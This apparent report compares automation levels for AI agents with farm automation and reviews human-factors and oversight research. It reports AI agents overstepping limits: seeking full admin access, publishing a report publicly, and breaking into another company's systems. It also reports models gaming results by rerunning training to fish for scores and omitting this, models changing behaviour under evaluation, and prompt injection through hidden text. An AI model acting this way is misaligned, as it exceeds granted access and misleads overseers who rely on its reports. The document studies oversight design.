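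Safin and Balta fill this gap with a scale made for software. They keep the five autonomy levels and add five levels of agency, their term for what the system can perceive and affect.

| Agency level | What the agent can do | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about material that someone supplies | The owner pastes in a log |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | The agent tries a repair in an isolated copy |
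| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | It reads the live logs and the code |
| 4 | Make changes that people can cheaply undo | It saves the repair as a draft |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | It refunds customers |

On their account, approving an action does not change whether it can be reversed. An owner who approves 500 mistaken refunds has as much trouble recovering the money as one who was never asked. A developer can, however, change the action itself. If the agent puts refunds on a pending list for a person to release, a mistaken refund costs nothing until it is released.

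They argue that the two scales constrain each other, so an agent should have less power to cause errors when a human has fewer chances to correct them. For example, an agent can run unattended all night if it only reads, but it needs a person at the consequential steps if it makes final changes. The argument is sound as a rule of thumb, although their curves illustrating it are sketches that aren't based on measurements.

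The distinction between level 4 and level 5 is also hard to maintain. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent classifies incoming documents for a public body and emails them to the responsible office. They rate the emails as reversible, partly because the human recipients can catch mistakes. But nobody can unsend a confidential document, and under their own rule the presence of a human shouldn't affect the rating. Deploying code raises the same difficulty, because an engineer can restore the old version in minutes but can't recover the orders that customers abandoned in the meantime.

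*Recursive Governance* more openly includes oversight in its measure of harm. It scores autonomy from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 to 10, but its example of an impact of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. Adding human approval would therefore lower both scores and make the system look safer, even if the approver were careless.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026), a checklist, separates the dimensions further. It scores autonomy alongside eleven other properties, including how many systems the agent reaches, how widely it could do harm, and whether people can reverse its actions. A high score on any one of them puts the agent in the top risk tier. The web-shop agent would be in that tier under all three settings, because its mistakes would be public. This is prudent for deciding which agents deserve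 scrutiny, but it doesn't help the owner choose between prompts and plan review, which is what the profile is for.

### The phases run together

A profile and a separate rating for reach describe the web-shop agent fairly well at any one moment, but the description starts to fail over a whole task because the phases repeat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The farm cycle also repeats, but a grower usually has days between diagnoses, while the web-shop agent might repeat its loop dozens of times in an hour. If its first repair fails, the agent forms a new diagnosis and picks a new repair, which the owner's approval of the original plan doesn't cover.

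*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents in chemistry, treats an agent as autonomous if it uses evidence to revise a consequential decision, such as a hypothesis or a plan, with no human decision in between. This test is more useful than counting loops, since most loops change nothing important. By this measure, an agent that runs a long fixed procedure with many tools has no autonomy. In the web shop example, the agent needs a person when it drops its theory about the payment code and starts to suspect the delivery charges.

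An AI agent can also change a system while investigating it. A soil probe leaves the field practically as it was, but an agent investigating a live shop might run a heavy search that slows the site for customers, or place a test order that the warehouse then ships. In plan mode, Claude Code may run commands to explore, so Anthropic has a second AI model check those commands or asks the user about any outside a read-only list. Even reading carries a risk that soil probes don't have, because an attacker can hide instructions in text, such as a customer review, and the agent may follow them. An agent at Safin and Balta's read-only level can't change a record in response, but the instructions may still lead it to a wrong diagnosis.

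The goal can also shift. The owner asked for the missing orders back, and the agent ended up working on failed payments, a narrower problem with a clear solution. Another agent might widen the task and offer every visitor a discount. A profile does not record the goal, which lies outside the three phases. Anthropic reports cases from its own offices of agents exceeding their requests. One agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to get a role with full administrative control. Another failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's automated check stopped both. Each agent was still pursuing something close to its assignment, and its profile would have looked the same before and after it overstepped.

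### The agent influences its own oversight

A farmer who checks a sprayer's map depends on the sprayer's cameras, but the sprayer doesn't write a justification for what it did. The web-shop agent justifies its actions in the plan it writes for the owner to approve and in the summary it writes afterwards. "Found and fixed a payment fault that was blocking orders" would be a true summary, but it would leave the owner believing that the problem was solved.

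Permission prompts have a related weakness, since each one shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request shows an acceptable tool, recipient and file name, but not what the file contains.

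Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps cut it to 32.5%. The fourth screen presented the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in a sentence, with links to the evidence. People who used it approved 24.2%. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens could have been zero, so the stronger result is that people did better with more facts. The study did not vary who wrote the information, so it does not measure how much an agent's own account misleads reviewers. The fourth screen did rely on a separate recorder of what the agent did, which at least removes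 the agent's control over the evidence.

An agent can also influence when a person gets to judge. In the ten levels, the designer decides when the machine needs consent. Level 9 lets the computer choose whether to tell the human afterwards, but no level lets it choose whether to ask first. Agents routinely make that choice. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the work always stops, from an escalation, where the agent stops because it judges that it should. An escalation protects the owner only if the agent notices that the task is beyond its ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email and manage files, judged that its agents could carry out sub-tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to their owner.

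On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as humans interrupt it, according to a summary that CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, reposted from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The agent's own questions are therefore a large part of the oversight that takes place. The comparison doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments, and an agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask.

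Instructions can change how often an agent asks for approval. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million "skills", which are shared files of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. They estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as an order to proceed without asking. In the sample they labelled by hand, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally. Most are there for convenience, and few owners are likely to read every skill their agent loads. It is therefore important to know what enforces an agent's level of automation. According to Anthropic, the software enforces permission rules in Claude Code, and the model's instructions cannot change them. But if an agent waits for approval only because its instructions say so, a further instruction can move it from level 5 to level 7.

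### The level depends on the tool, the session and the reviewer

A farm profile describes one job and usually holds until the job ends. The web-shop agent may have a different level for each tool. Its owner might let it read logs freely, require it to ask before editing code, and forbid it to handle refunds. These rules also change over time. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

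Levels change within a session too. A user can switch modes with a keystroke, and when approving a command or a plan, may have the option to hand later reviews to an AI. If the AI reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the human. Changes like these also complicate the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose, in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent operates. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. An accurate profile of the web-shop agent would therefore need a date and a list of tools, and the owner could still make it out of date the same day.

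The reviewer in these cases is a second AI system that checks the agent's actions and blocks some of them. Anthropic has made this arrangement the default for most users of Claude Code. The ten levels cover only two parties, a human and a computer, so this system has two levels. The agent is at level 5 in relation to its reviewer, because its actions wait for approval. The two AI systems together are at level 7 or 8 in relation to the owner.

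The five roles don't guarantee human oversight, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. When one agent gives work to a second, the first may approve the second's actions, so a system can sit at the approver level with no human in it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. A profile should therefore state who approves the agent's actions, and count a level as human oversight only where a human does.

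### Aims of its own

The ten-level scale describes what a machine may do at each level, on the assumption that it will work as designed. A controller at level 5, for example, waits for the grower's approval and does not try to influence the answer. Nobody can yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as their designers intended. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research point out that AI companies have no reliable method for training models to pursue only the goals their developers intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went far beyond their assigned task and broke into another company's systems, and Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents that year in which leading AI companies temporarily lost control of their agents.

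Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit a bored approver and gradually win consent for riskier actions. The agent would stay at the approver level throughout, and every record would show that a human had agreed.

Testing is less reassuring for the same reason. A test strip reveals a sprayer's bad threshold because the sprayer behaves the same way in the rest of the field. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour accordingly. An owner who watches the web-shop agent for a week and then turns off the prompts is relying on it to behave the same way when nobody is watching.

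## Choosing a level for each phase: what experiments on people show

The levels chosen in an automation profile affect the people who work with the machine. Human-factors researchers study this by giving people the same task at several levels of automation and then making the automation fail. They usually measure how good the results are while the automation works, how demanding the work feels (workload), how well people know what is going on (situation awareness), and how well they cope after the failure.

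### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave 30 people a simulated control task that kept changing while they worked. A computer took over different combinations of four functions: monitoring the displays (diagnosis), generating options and selecting one (both decision-making), and implementing it (performing). The automation failed several times.

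Automating implementation improved results most, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered worse if the computer had been doing the implementing. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised awareness, but improved results only slightly.

Results were significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Perhaps people lost time reading the computer's options while trying to produce their own. A grower sketching an irrigation plan while the controller proposes three others might have the same trouble.

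Thirty people is a small sample for so many arrangements, but the experiment gives a reason to set the level of automation separately for each phase, because handing over the choice had different drawbacks from handing over the action.

### Advice that turns out to be wrong

Automation can also give wrong advice while it keeps running, which is harder to notice than a breakdown. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with 27 commercial pilots in a flight simulator. Each flew 20 approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The status display automated part of the diagnosis, while the command display also chose the response.

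Both displays helped when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

A command display is at level 4 of the ten-level scale and cannot act on its own. Its wrong commands still caused harm, so leaving the final decision to a person is weak protection by itself.

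Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a related pattern in 2007. Eighteen people chose targets in a simulated military command task, with help from either an information aid or one of three decision aids. When the aids were usually right, their occasional errors harmed people's decisions more if the aid recommended an action than if it only supplied information. When the aids were less reliable, errors by both kinds of aid harmed decisions. This suggests that a wrong recommendation can be more dangerous when the aid has a good record, because people have less reason to check it.

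*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a system in which the computer found and identified a target and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots under this partial automation responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and both forms of automation produced less tracking error than manual control. Leaving pilots one consequential decision seems to have kept them attentive while preserving the benefit of automation.

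### Eighteen experiments combined

Small experiments like these often disagree. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. They counted both a higher level and a later stage as more automation.

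They used Kendall's tau, which compares the systems two at a time. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in which the result rises with automation, minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. Three systems make three pairs, so if the result rises in one and falls in two, tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Tau ranges from −1, when every step up in automation lowered the result, to +1, when every step raised it.

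| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Results after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but just short of statistical significance |

Each step up in automation seems to bring some benefit and some added risk. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. So the averages don't support the popular advice that a medium level is best.

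The team's most useful claim for a designer is that risk rises fastest when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action, which on a farm is the step from diagnosis to decision-making. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau for results after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, and so are ready when the machine stops.

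That figure is weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured results after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysts, and the meta-analysts chose the six after seeing the main results. But the breakdown measure also leaves out evidence that supports the claim. It covers only cases in which the automation stopped completely, so it excludes the wrong commands in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. Their study enters the meta-analysis only as a tau of +1 for results while the aid worked.

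Ranking whole systems also hides differences between the phases. Endsley and Kaber's experiment contributes a tau of 0.025 for results after a breakdown, which is almost no relation, even though they found that recovery was worse when the computer had handled implementation.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether each pair would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each student encountered 30 conflicts in an hour and a half, and both versions of the automation missed the same six.

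Students with the higher level took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and the higher level did not significantly lower workload. However, students with the lower level intervened more often when aircraft were not in conflict.

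The experiment supports the idea that people take over more slowly from more automated systems, but it doesn't show why. The lower level of automation only pointed things out, while the higher level chose the action and carried it out, so the delay could come from losing practice at either task.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked students every three minutes how they felt. When a student's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, that student became 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. Students did better as their trust in the automation rose. The study did not reproduce the same group's earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down. Designers should therefore be wary of any rule that users must trust a system less.

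### Trained crews are harder to predict

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task that day. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone else, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. While the automation worked, more of it made results worse in one of the four experiments, better in another and no different in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured results after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

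A zero in this ranking means only that no difference was statistically significant, which is common in experiments with small groups of experts. Even so, experiments on professionals doing their own jobs gave almost no support to the general rule about takeovers.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their awareness rose with automation, although the effect predicts that it should fall. Workload and the handling of failures also did not change as predicted.

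Supporters of the effect objected in the same year. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that the study did not properly test the effect because a valve in the plant failed, not the automation. The automation, a system that guided operators through test procedures, kept working, and more help from a working aid might well improve how operators handle a broken valve.

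They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They added that the study did not measure routine results and, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect a difference. However, the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

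The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study can't refute the claim about automation that fails. The study is still useful evidence about a common situation in control rooms, where the plant malfunctions while the aid keeps working. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to complex workplaces.

Later work on other kinds of automation has not produced a simpler rule. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), 28 people controlled robots through a brain interface at three levels of automation. Full automation lowered their workload, but sharing control with the robot felt about as demanding as working manually. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies with conflicting results on whether workload differs from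 manual driving and how much drivers look away from the road.

Studies of AI advice also disagree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that the studies it covers tested systems only at levels 4 and 5 of the ten-level scale. Even at level 4, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether experts show automation bias. The level number was evidently too coarse to predict how people would respond.

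### Whether levels help a designer

David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, later acknowledged that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results, but he still defends levels of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he calls them "handy" and argues that researchers should not discard them before they have a replacement. He also points to the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for cars, and he wants finer-grained models that predict human behaviour better.

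Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictions isn't useful for safety-critical work. They doubt that more detail will help, because the models need a lot of data on how people behave in each kind of system. They quote Price's 1985 judgement that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

Some industries have tried levels and given them up. A 2013 report for the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had begun with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots but dropped it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations, which a single hierarchy can't rank. At a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody was.

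The car scale that Kaber cites leaves out automatic emergency braking, which can brake the car without waiting for the driver.

Automation profiles partly answer the airlines' complaint by allowing a separate level for each phase. But Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if every system gets its own set of scales, the levels will describe each case accurately but predict nothing about the next one. This criticism is fair, because predicting how well a person will cope requires evidence from people doing that particular job.

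Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is more hopeful and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. NASA slides for designers present a simpler version, which reduces the four stages to two: assessing the situation and deciding what to do about it. The slides add that a failure does less harm if people can see what the automation is doing.

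Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich instead propose "coactive design", in which the designer starts by working out how the human and the machine depend on each other. They call this step interdependence analysis. In the web shop, an agent can count failed payments across thousands of log entries, but only the owner may know that a popular product went out of stock last week. The agent needs that fact for its diagnosis, and the owner needs the payment count to judge the proposed repair. A profile would list diagnosis as "nearly all by the agent" and leave out both needs.

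An analysis of who needs what from whom is more useful while designers are still inventing the system, and levels are a compact way to record the result. Jamieson and Skraaning add that levels lead designers to ask too few questions. In their work on nuclear plants, research on levels didn't help them decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, or which crew member should deal with them. Anyone who runs a team of AI agents has to answer much the same questions.

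Levels of automation are still used for new AI systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) picks a level for each stage according to the setting and the abilities of the people and the AI. It also requires that a system can drop to a lower level when something goes wrong, so that people can intervene in detail. Given the research on takeovers, people also have to still know how to work at that lower level.

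### What follows for each phase

These experiments tested narrow automation, such as icing aids and conflict detectors, and the experimenters decided in advance when each would fail. An AI agent has a much wider job and can fail in ways nobody planned. The findings are therefore a better guide to how automation affects people than to how an agent will behave.

For performing, the evidence supports automation when a slow or clumsy takeover would be tolerable. In the air traffic experiment, the student using the higher level lost about 12 seconds on each of six missed conflicts, or roughly 73 seconds in all, but was spared 24 others. By a rough calculation, the higher level would save time overall if each of those 24 took more than about three seconds to handle. But a second lost while two aircraft converge matters much more than a second saved during a quiet stretch, so the designer has to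 weigh how serious a failure would be as well as how often it would happen. Where takeovers matter, people should keep doing some of the work by hand.

A programmer who uses a coding agent can lose practice much as the students did, but the owner of the web shop may never have been able to write code. For that owner, recovery means restoring an earlier version or finding a programmer, and the experiments on returning to manual control provide little evidence about either.

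For decision-making, moderate evidence supports showing people information about the situation and letting them choose, at least where advice can be wrong and mistakes are serious. The best evidence comes from small experiments in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. If the machine does make recommendations, designers should not count human approval as a safeguard until someone has tested whether people reject bad ones. None of the aids tested presented a plan of many linked steps with reasons for each, as an agent does, so later experiments with agents are a better guide to how people review such plans.

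Diagnosis looks like the safest phase to automate, but this result may depend heavily on how the researchers set up their tasks. In the air traffic experiment, every aircraft stayed on the screen whether or not the automation highlighted it, and the students had practised judging conflicts without help, so they could look at the map and notice a conflicting pair the automation had missed. An owner who asks an AI agent why orders have dropped may see only the agent's explanation and not the evidence it overlooked, which is still in the logs.

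## Checking the diagnosis

To judge an agent's diagnosis, the owner of the web shop needs some evidence that the agent did not write, because rereading an explanation is not enough to check it.

### Why later checks miss a wrong diagnosis

People who review a plan mostly ask whether it would fix the problem as described, and people who watch the actions ask whether they match the plan. Neither question tests the diagnosis. In the web shop, undoing the update is a sensible response to failed payments, and the agent's edits match the plan exactly. A careful reviewer could approve both, even though most of the missing orders have another cause.

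Software tests have the same weakness. An agent that has blamed the payment code will test the payment code, and the test will pass. The agent may also report, correctly, that failed payments have fallen from 20 a day to none. Only the number of orders could reveal the mistake, but sales vary from day to day, so the owner has to wait before judging. A rise from 140 orders to 160 might even look like the start of a full recovery.

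A wrong diagnosis is therefore cheapest to correct before anyone starts choosing a remedy.

### Four ways to check, and what they cost

The most direct check is to look at the raw evidence, such as the milk of a cow that the robot has flagged or the shop's logs. The reviewer should choose which pieces to look at, because the examples in an agent's report are likely to be the ones that fit its explanation. Suppose the agent blames payment errors for the shop's abandoned baskets, and the owner opens the records of three baskets at random. If only a third of the baskets ended in a payment error, the chance that all three did is under 4%, so a few minutes' work could expose a bad explanation. The main drawback is that an owner who lacks the skill to read the records has to ask the agent to interpret them, and is then relying on the agent again.

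A reviewer can also diagnose the problem before seeing the machine's diagnosis, but doing the work twice uses up much of the time that the machine saved. It is quicker to write down beforehand what a good explanation would have to cover. The shop owner needs only one line, saying that 60 orders a day have been missing since a certain date. The owner would then immediately see that a report of 20 failed payments is incomplete.

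A second measurement helps if it can go wrong for different reasons from the first. The payment company's records are a better check on the shop's logs than another reading of the same logs. If two methods are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong only 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when the second repeats every mistake of the first. A second AI model that reads the same logs probably falls between these two cases. A second measurement also takes labour, money or time, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

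Finally, the reviewer can ask what would show the diagnosis to be wrong. If a faulty update to card payments caused the whole drop, customers who pay by bank transfer should be ordering as much as before, and the drop should have started on the day of the update. The owner can ask about both without reading code, and the agent can look up the answers in minutes. But thinking of a good question takes some knowledge of the business, and if the agent proposes the test, it may propose one that its explanation would pass even if it were wrong.

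An owner could do all four for a single important diagnosis. Checking is harder when a machine produces diagnoses all day, as milking robots have done for three decades.

### The arithmetic of udder alerts

Mastitis is an inflammation of the udder, usually caused by infection. Clinical mastitis has visible signs, such as clots in the milk, while in subclinical mastitis the milk looks normal. No milker stands beside a milking robot to notice the clots, so its sensors have to raise an alert.

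Sensitivity and specificity measure how well milking robots detect infection. Sensitivity is the share of infected milkings that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy milkings that don't. In a hypothetical example, a robot with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 10,000 milkings, of which 20 are infected.

The robot flags 16 of the 20 infected milkings (80%) and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 healthy milkings, which adds about 100 false alerts. Healthy milkings so outnumber infected ones that only 16 of the roughly 116 alerts, or about 14%, are correct, even though the robot classifies 99% of healthy milkings correctly.

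*Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) calls this share of correct alerts the success rate. It gives the same 80% and 99% as the minimum for a detection system, in line with an annex to the international standard for milking robots, which was still under discussion at the time. But it puts clinical mastitis at about 4 cases in 10,000 milkings, fewer than the illustration's 20. With 4 cases, only about 3% of alerts are correct.

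Real systems may do worse. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) reports on robots on Bavarian farms, where sensitivity ranged from 31% to 78% and specificity from 79% to 97%, depending on the manufacturer. The last two rows of the table apply the best pair of figures and the worst pair to every milking, although neither pair necessarily came from a single manufacturer.

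| Inputs | Infected, per 10,000 milkings | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 20 | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Same robot, published frequency | 4 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Best Bavarian figures: 78% and 97% | 4 | 3 | 300 | 1% |
| Worst Bavarian figures: 31% and 79% | 4 | 1 | 2,099 | under 0.1% |

The number of false alerts also affects how much checking the farmer has to do. A robot that does 150 milkings a day takes about 67 days to reach 10,000 milkings. With the specificity in the first two rows, it would raise fewer than two alerts a day, which a farmer could easily check. With the best Bavarian figures, it would raise four or five a day, and with the worst, more than 30.

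Better sensors would help, but current ones are far from accurate enough. For half of the alerts to be correct at the published frequency, the robot could raise only about 3 false alerts per 10,000 milkings, a specificity of 99.97%. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but also makes the robot miss more sick cows.

Published accuracy figures also need care because they depend on how long before or after an alert a case can appear and still count as a success. Hogeveen and colleagues recommend a window of at most 48 hours. The studies they reviewed used windows of up to 17 days, and longer windows produced better scores. An alert two weeks early may count as correct in a study, but the farmer who examines the cow that day finds nothing wrong. None of the 16 papers on detection models that Hogeveen and colleagues reviewed met their requirements.

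### What farmers do with the alerts

The standard advice is to look at every cow on the alert list. Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, studied how far farmers follow this advice on seven farms around one village in the northern Netherlands. According to *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (automatic milking system) (2013), the research team visited each farm five times, asked the farmer about that day's alerts, then inspected the milk of every cow on the list and tested it for subclinical infection.

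The farmers checked 15 of 421 alerts. Ten of those 15 were clinical mastitis, but the list contained 39 clinical cases, so the farmers missed 29, or 74%.

The farmers chose quite skilfully which alerts to check. Two-thirds of the alerts they checked were clinical cases, compared with 7% of those they skipped. They looked for an alarming change in milk yield, a failed milking, or clots on the milk filter combined with a high electrical conductivity reading. The filter is a good second measurement because it catches clots regardless of the sensor readings. But the farmers used it to decide which cows to ignore, and most of the sick cows had left too little trace to prompt a check.

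The farmers also tended to skip cows that kept reappearing on the list. Only 5% of repeated alerts were clinical cases, compared with 13% of new ones, but the repeats still included 9 of the 39 clinical cases. Another 42% of repeated alerts came from subclinical infections, so a farmer who saw nothing wrong with the milk and concluded that the alert was false would often have been mistaken. Whether an alert is false depends on whether the farmer wants to find visible disease or any infection.

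Checking every alert would have meant examining about 12 cows per farm each day. In a milking parlour, the cow is already in front of the milker when the alert appears, but with a robot, the farmer has to find her in the barn and fetch her. Hogeveen and colleagues argue that robots therefore need a lower rate of false alerts.

Seven farms is a small sample, and the farmers had to be motivated to take part, so other farmers may check even less. The study also examined only cows that the robot had flagged. If the robots flagged 80% of clinical cases and the farmers found 26% of those, robot and farmer together would have caught about 21% of all clinical cases.

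How much harm this does is uncertain. EU rules require farmers to withhold visibly abnormal milk, but *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* leaves open whether farmers find the missed cases a few days later, whether treatment works as well by then, and how many cows recover without it. *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches* warns that false alerts can have the opposite effect, leading farmers to overestimate how many cows need treatment.

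People checking a machine's diagnoses can make mistakes because of frequent false alarms, as well as automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine too much. These farmers had learned that most alerts led to nothing, so they missed the real cases along with the false alarms.

### When an agent interprets its own results

A milking robot's alert is easy to doubt because it comes with little explanation. An AI agent usually presents its diagnosis with reasons and numbers, which can make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

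In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee and a single attempt at each task, with no human help. The best models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results.

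Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a misdiagnosis in *We tried to automate Epoch*. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra treated these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused them.

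A reviewer who checked only the later steps would have found little wrong, because the 22% was a correct count and a chart of it would have been accurate. To catch the error, the reviewer could have opened a few of the failed runs and seen that they had used up their budget. The reviewer could also have caught it by asking what would show the finding to be wrong, because the obvious test is to raise the budget and see whether the failures disappear.

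Newer models still fall short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met it, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

An agent can also produce misleading evidence by choosing which results to report. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave the models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training AI. Neither came close to the human-made method used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, so that a lucky run could pass for an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them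 out.

Reporting only the best of several runs can inflate a result. Suppose a worthless method has no effect on the score, but chance moves the score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the true value, and a reader who sees only that run can't tell it from a real gain. The reader can ask how many runs there were and see all of them, or run the method again, since a lucky score is unlikely to repeat.

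Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, although the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which they conclude undercuts the value of using AI for such research.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Epoch AI's reviewers were experts looking for faults. Medicine provides evidence about professionals who review AI advice as part of a diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology (the examination of tissue for disease), found automation bias. It also found anchoring bias, in which people's estimates shift towards a figure they have already seen. Time pressure made the anchoring worse.

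People who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI. This made them less vulnerable to its mistakes, but according to the study, it may also lead them to underuse its correct advice.

Anchoring is a good reason to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, and the AI's estimate is 60%. If the pathologist has already written down 40%, the gap is obvious and is a reason to look again. If the 60% was on the screen from the start, the pathologist might settle on 55% and never notice a disagreement.

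But the pathology findings do not show how much automation bias would fall if reviewers made their own judgment before seeing the machine's. People can anchor on their first answer, especially once they have written it down. Reviewers might then reject more of the machine's correct answers as well as more of its mistakes.

How far the pathologist should move towards the machine's estimate depends on which of them is usually more accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the view that a rational person would move about halfway towards outside advice, which here means moving from 40% to 50%. That is right if both estimates are equally accurate. More generally, if h is the typical size of the human's errors and m that of the machine's, the best share of the distance to move is h² / (h² + m²). If the machine's errors are typically half as large as the human's, the share is 4/5, and the pathologist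 should move from 40% to 56%.

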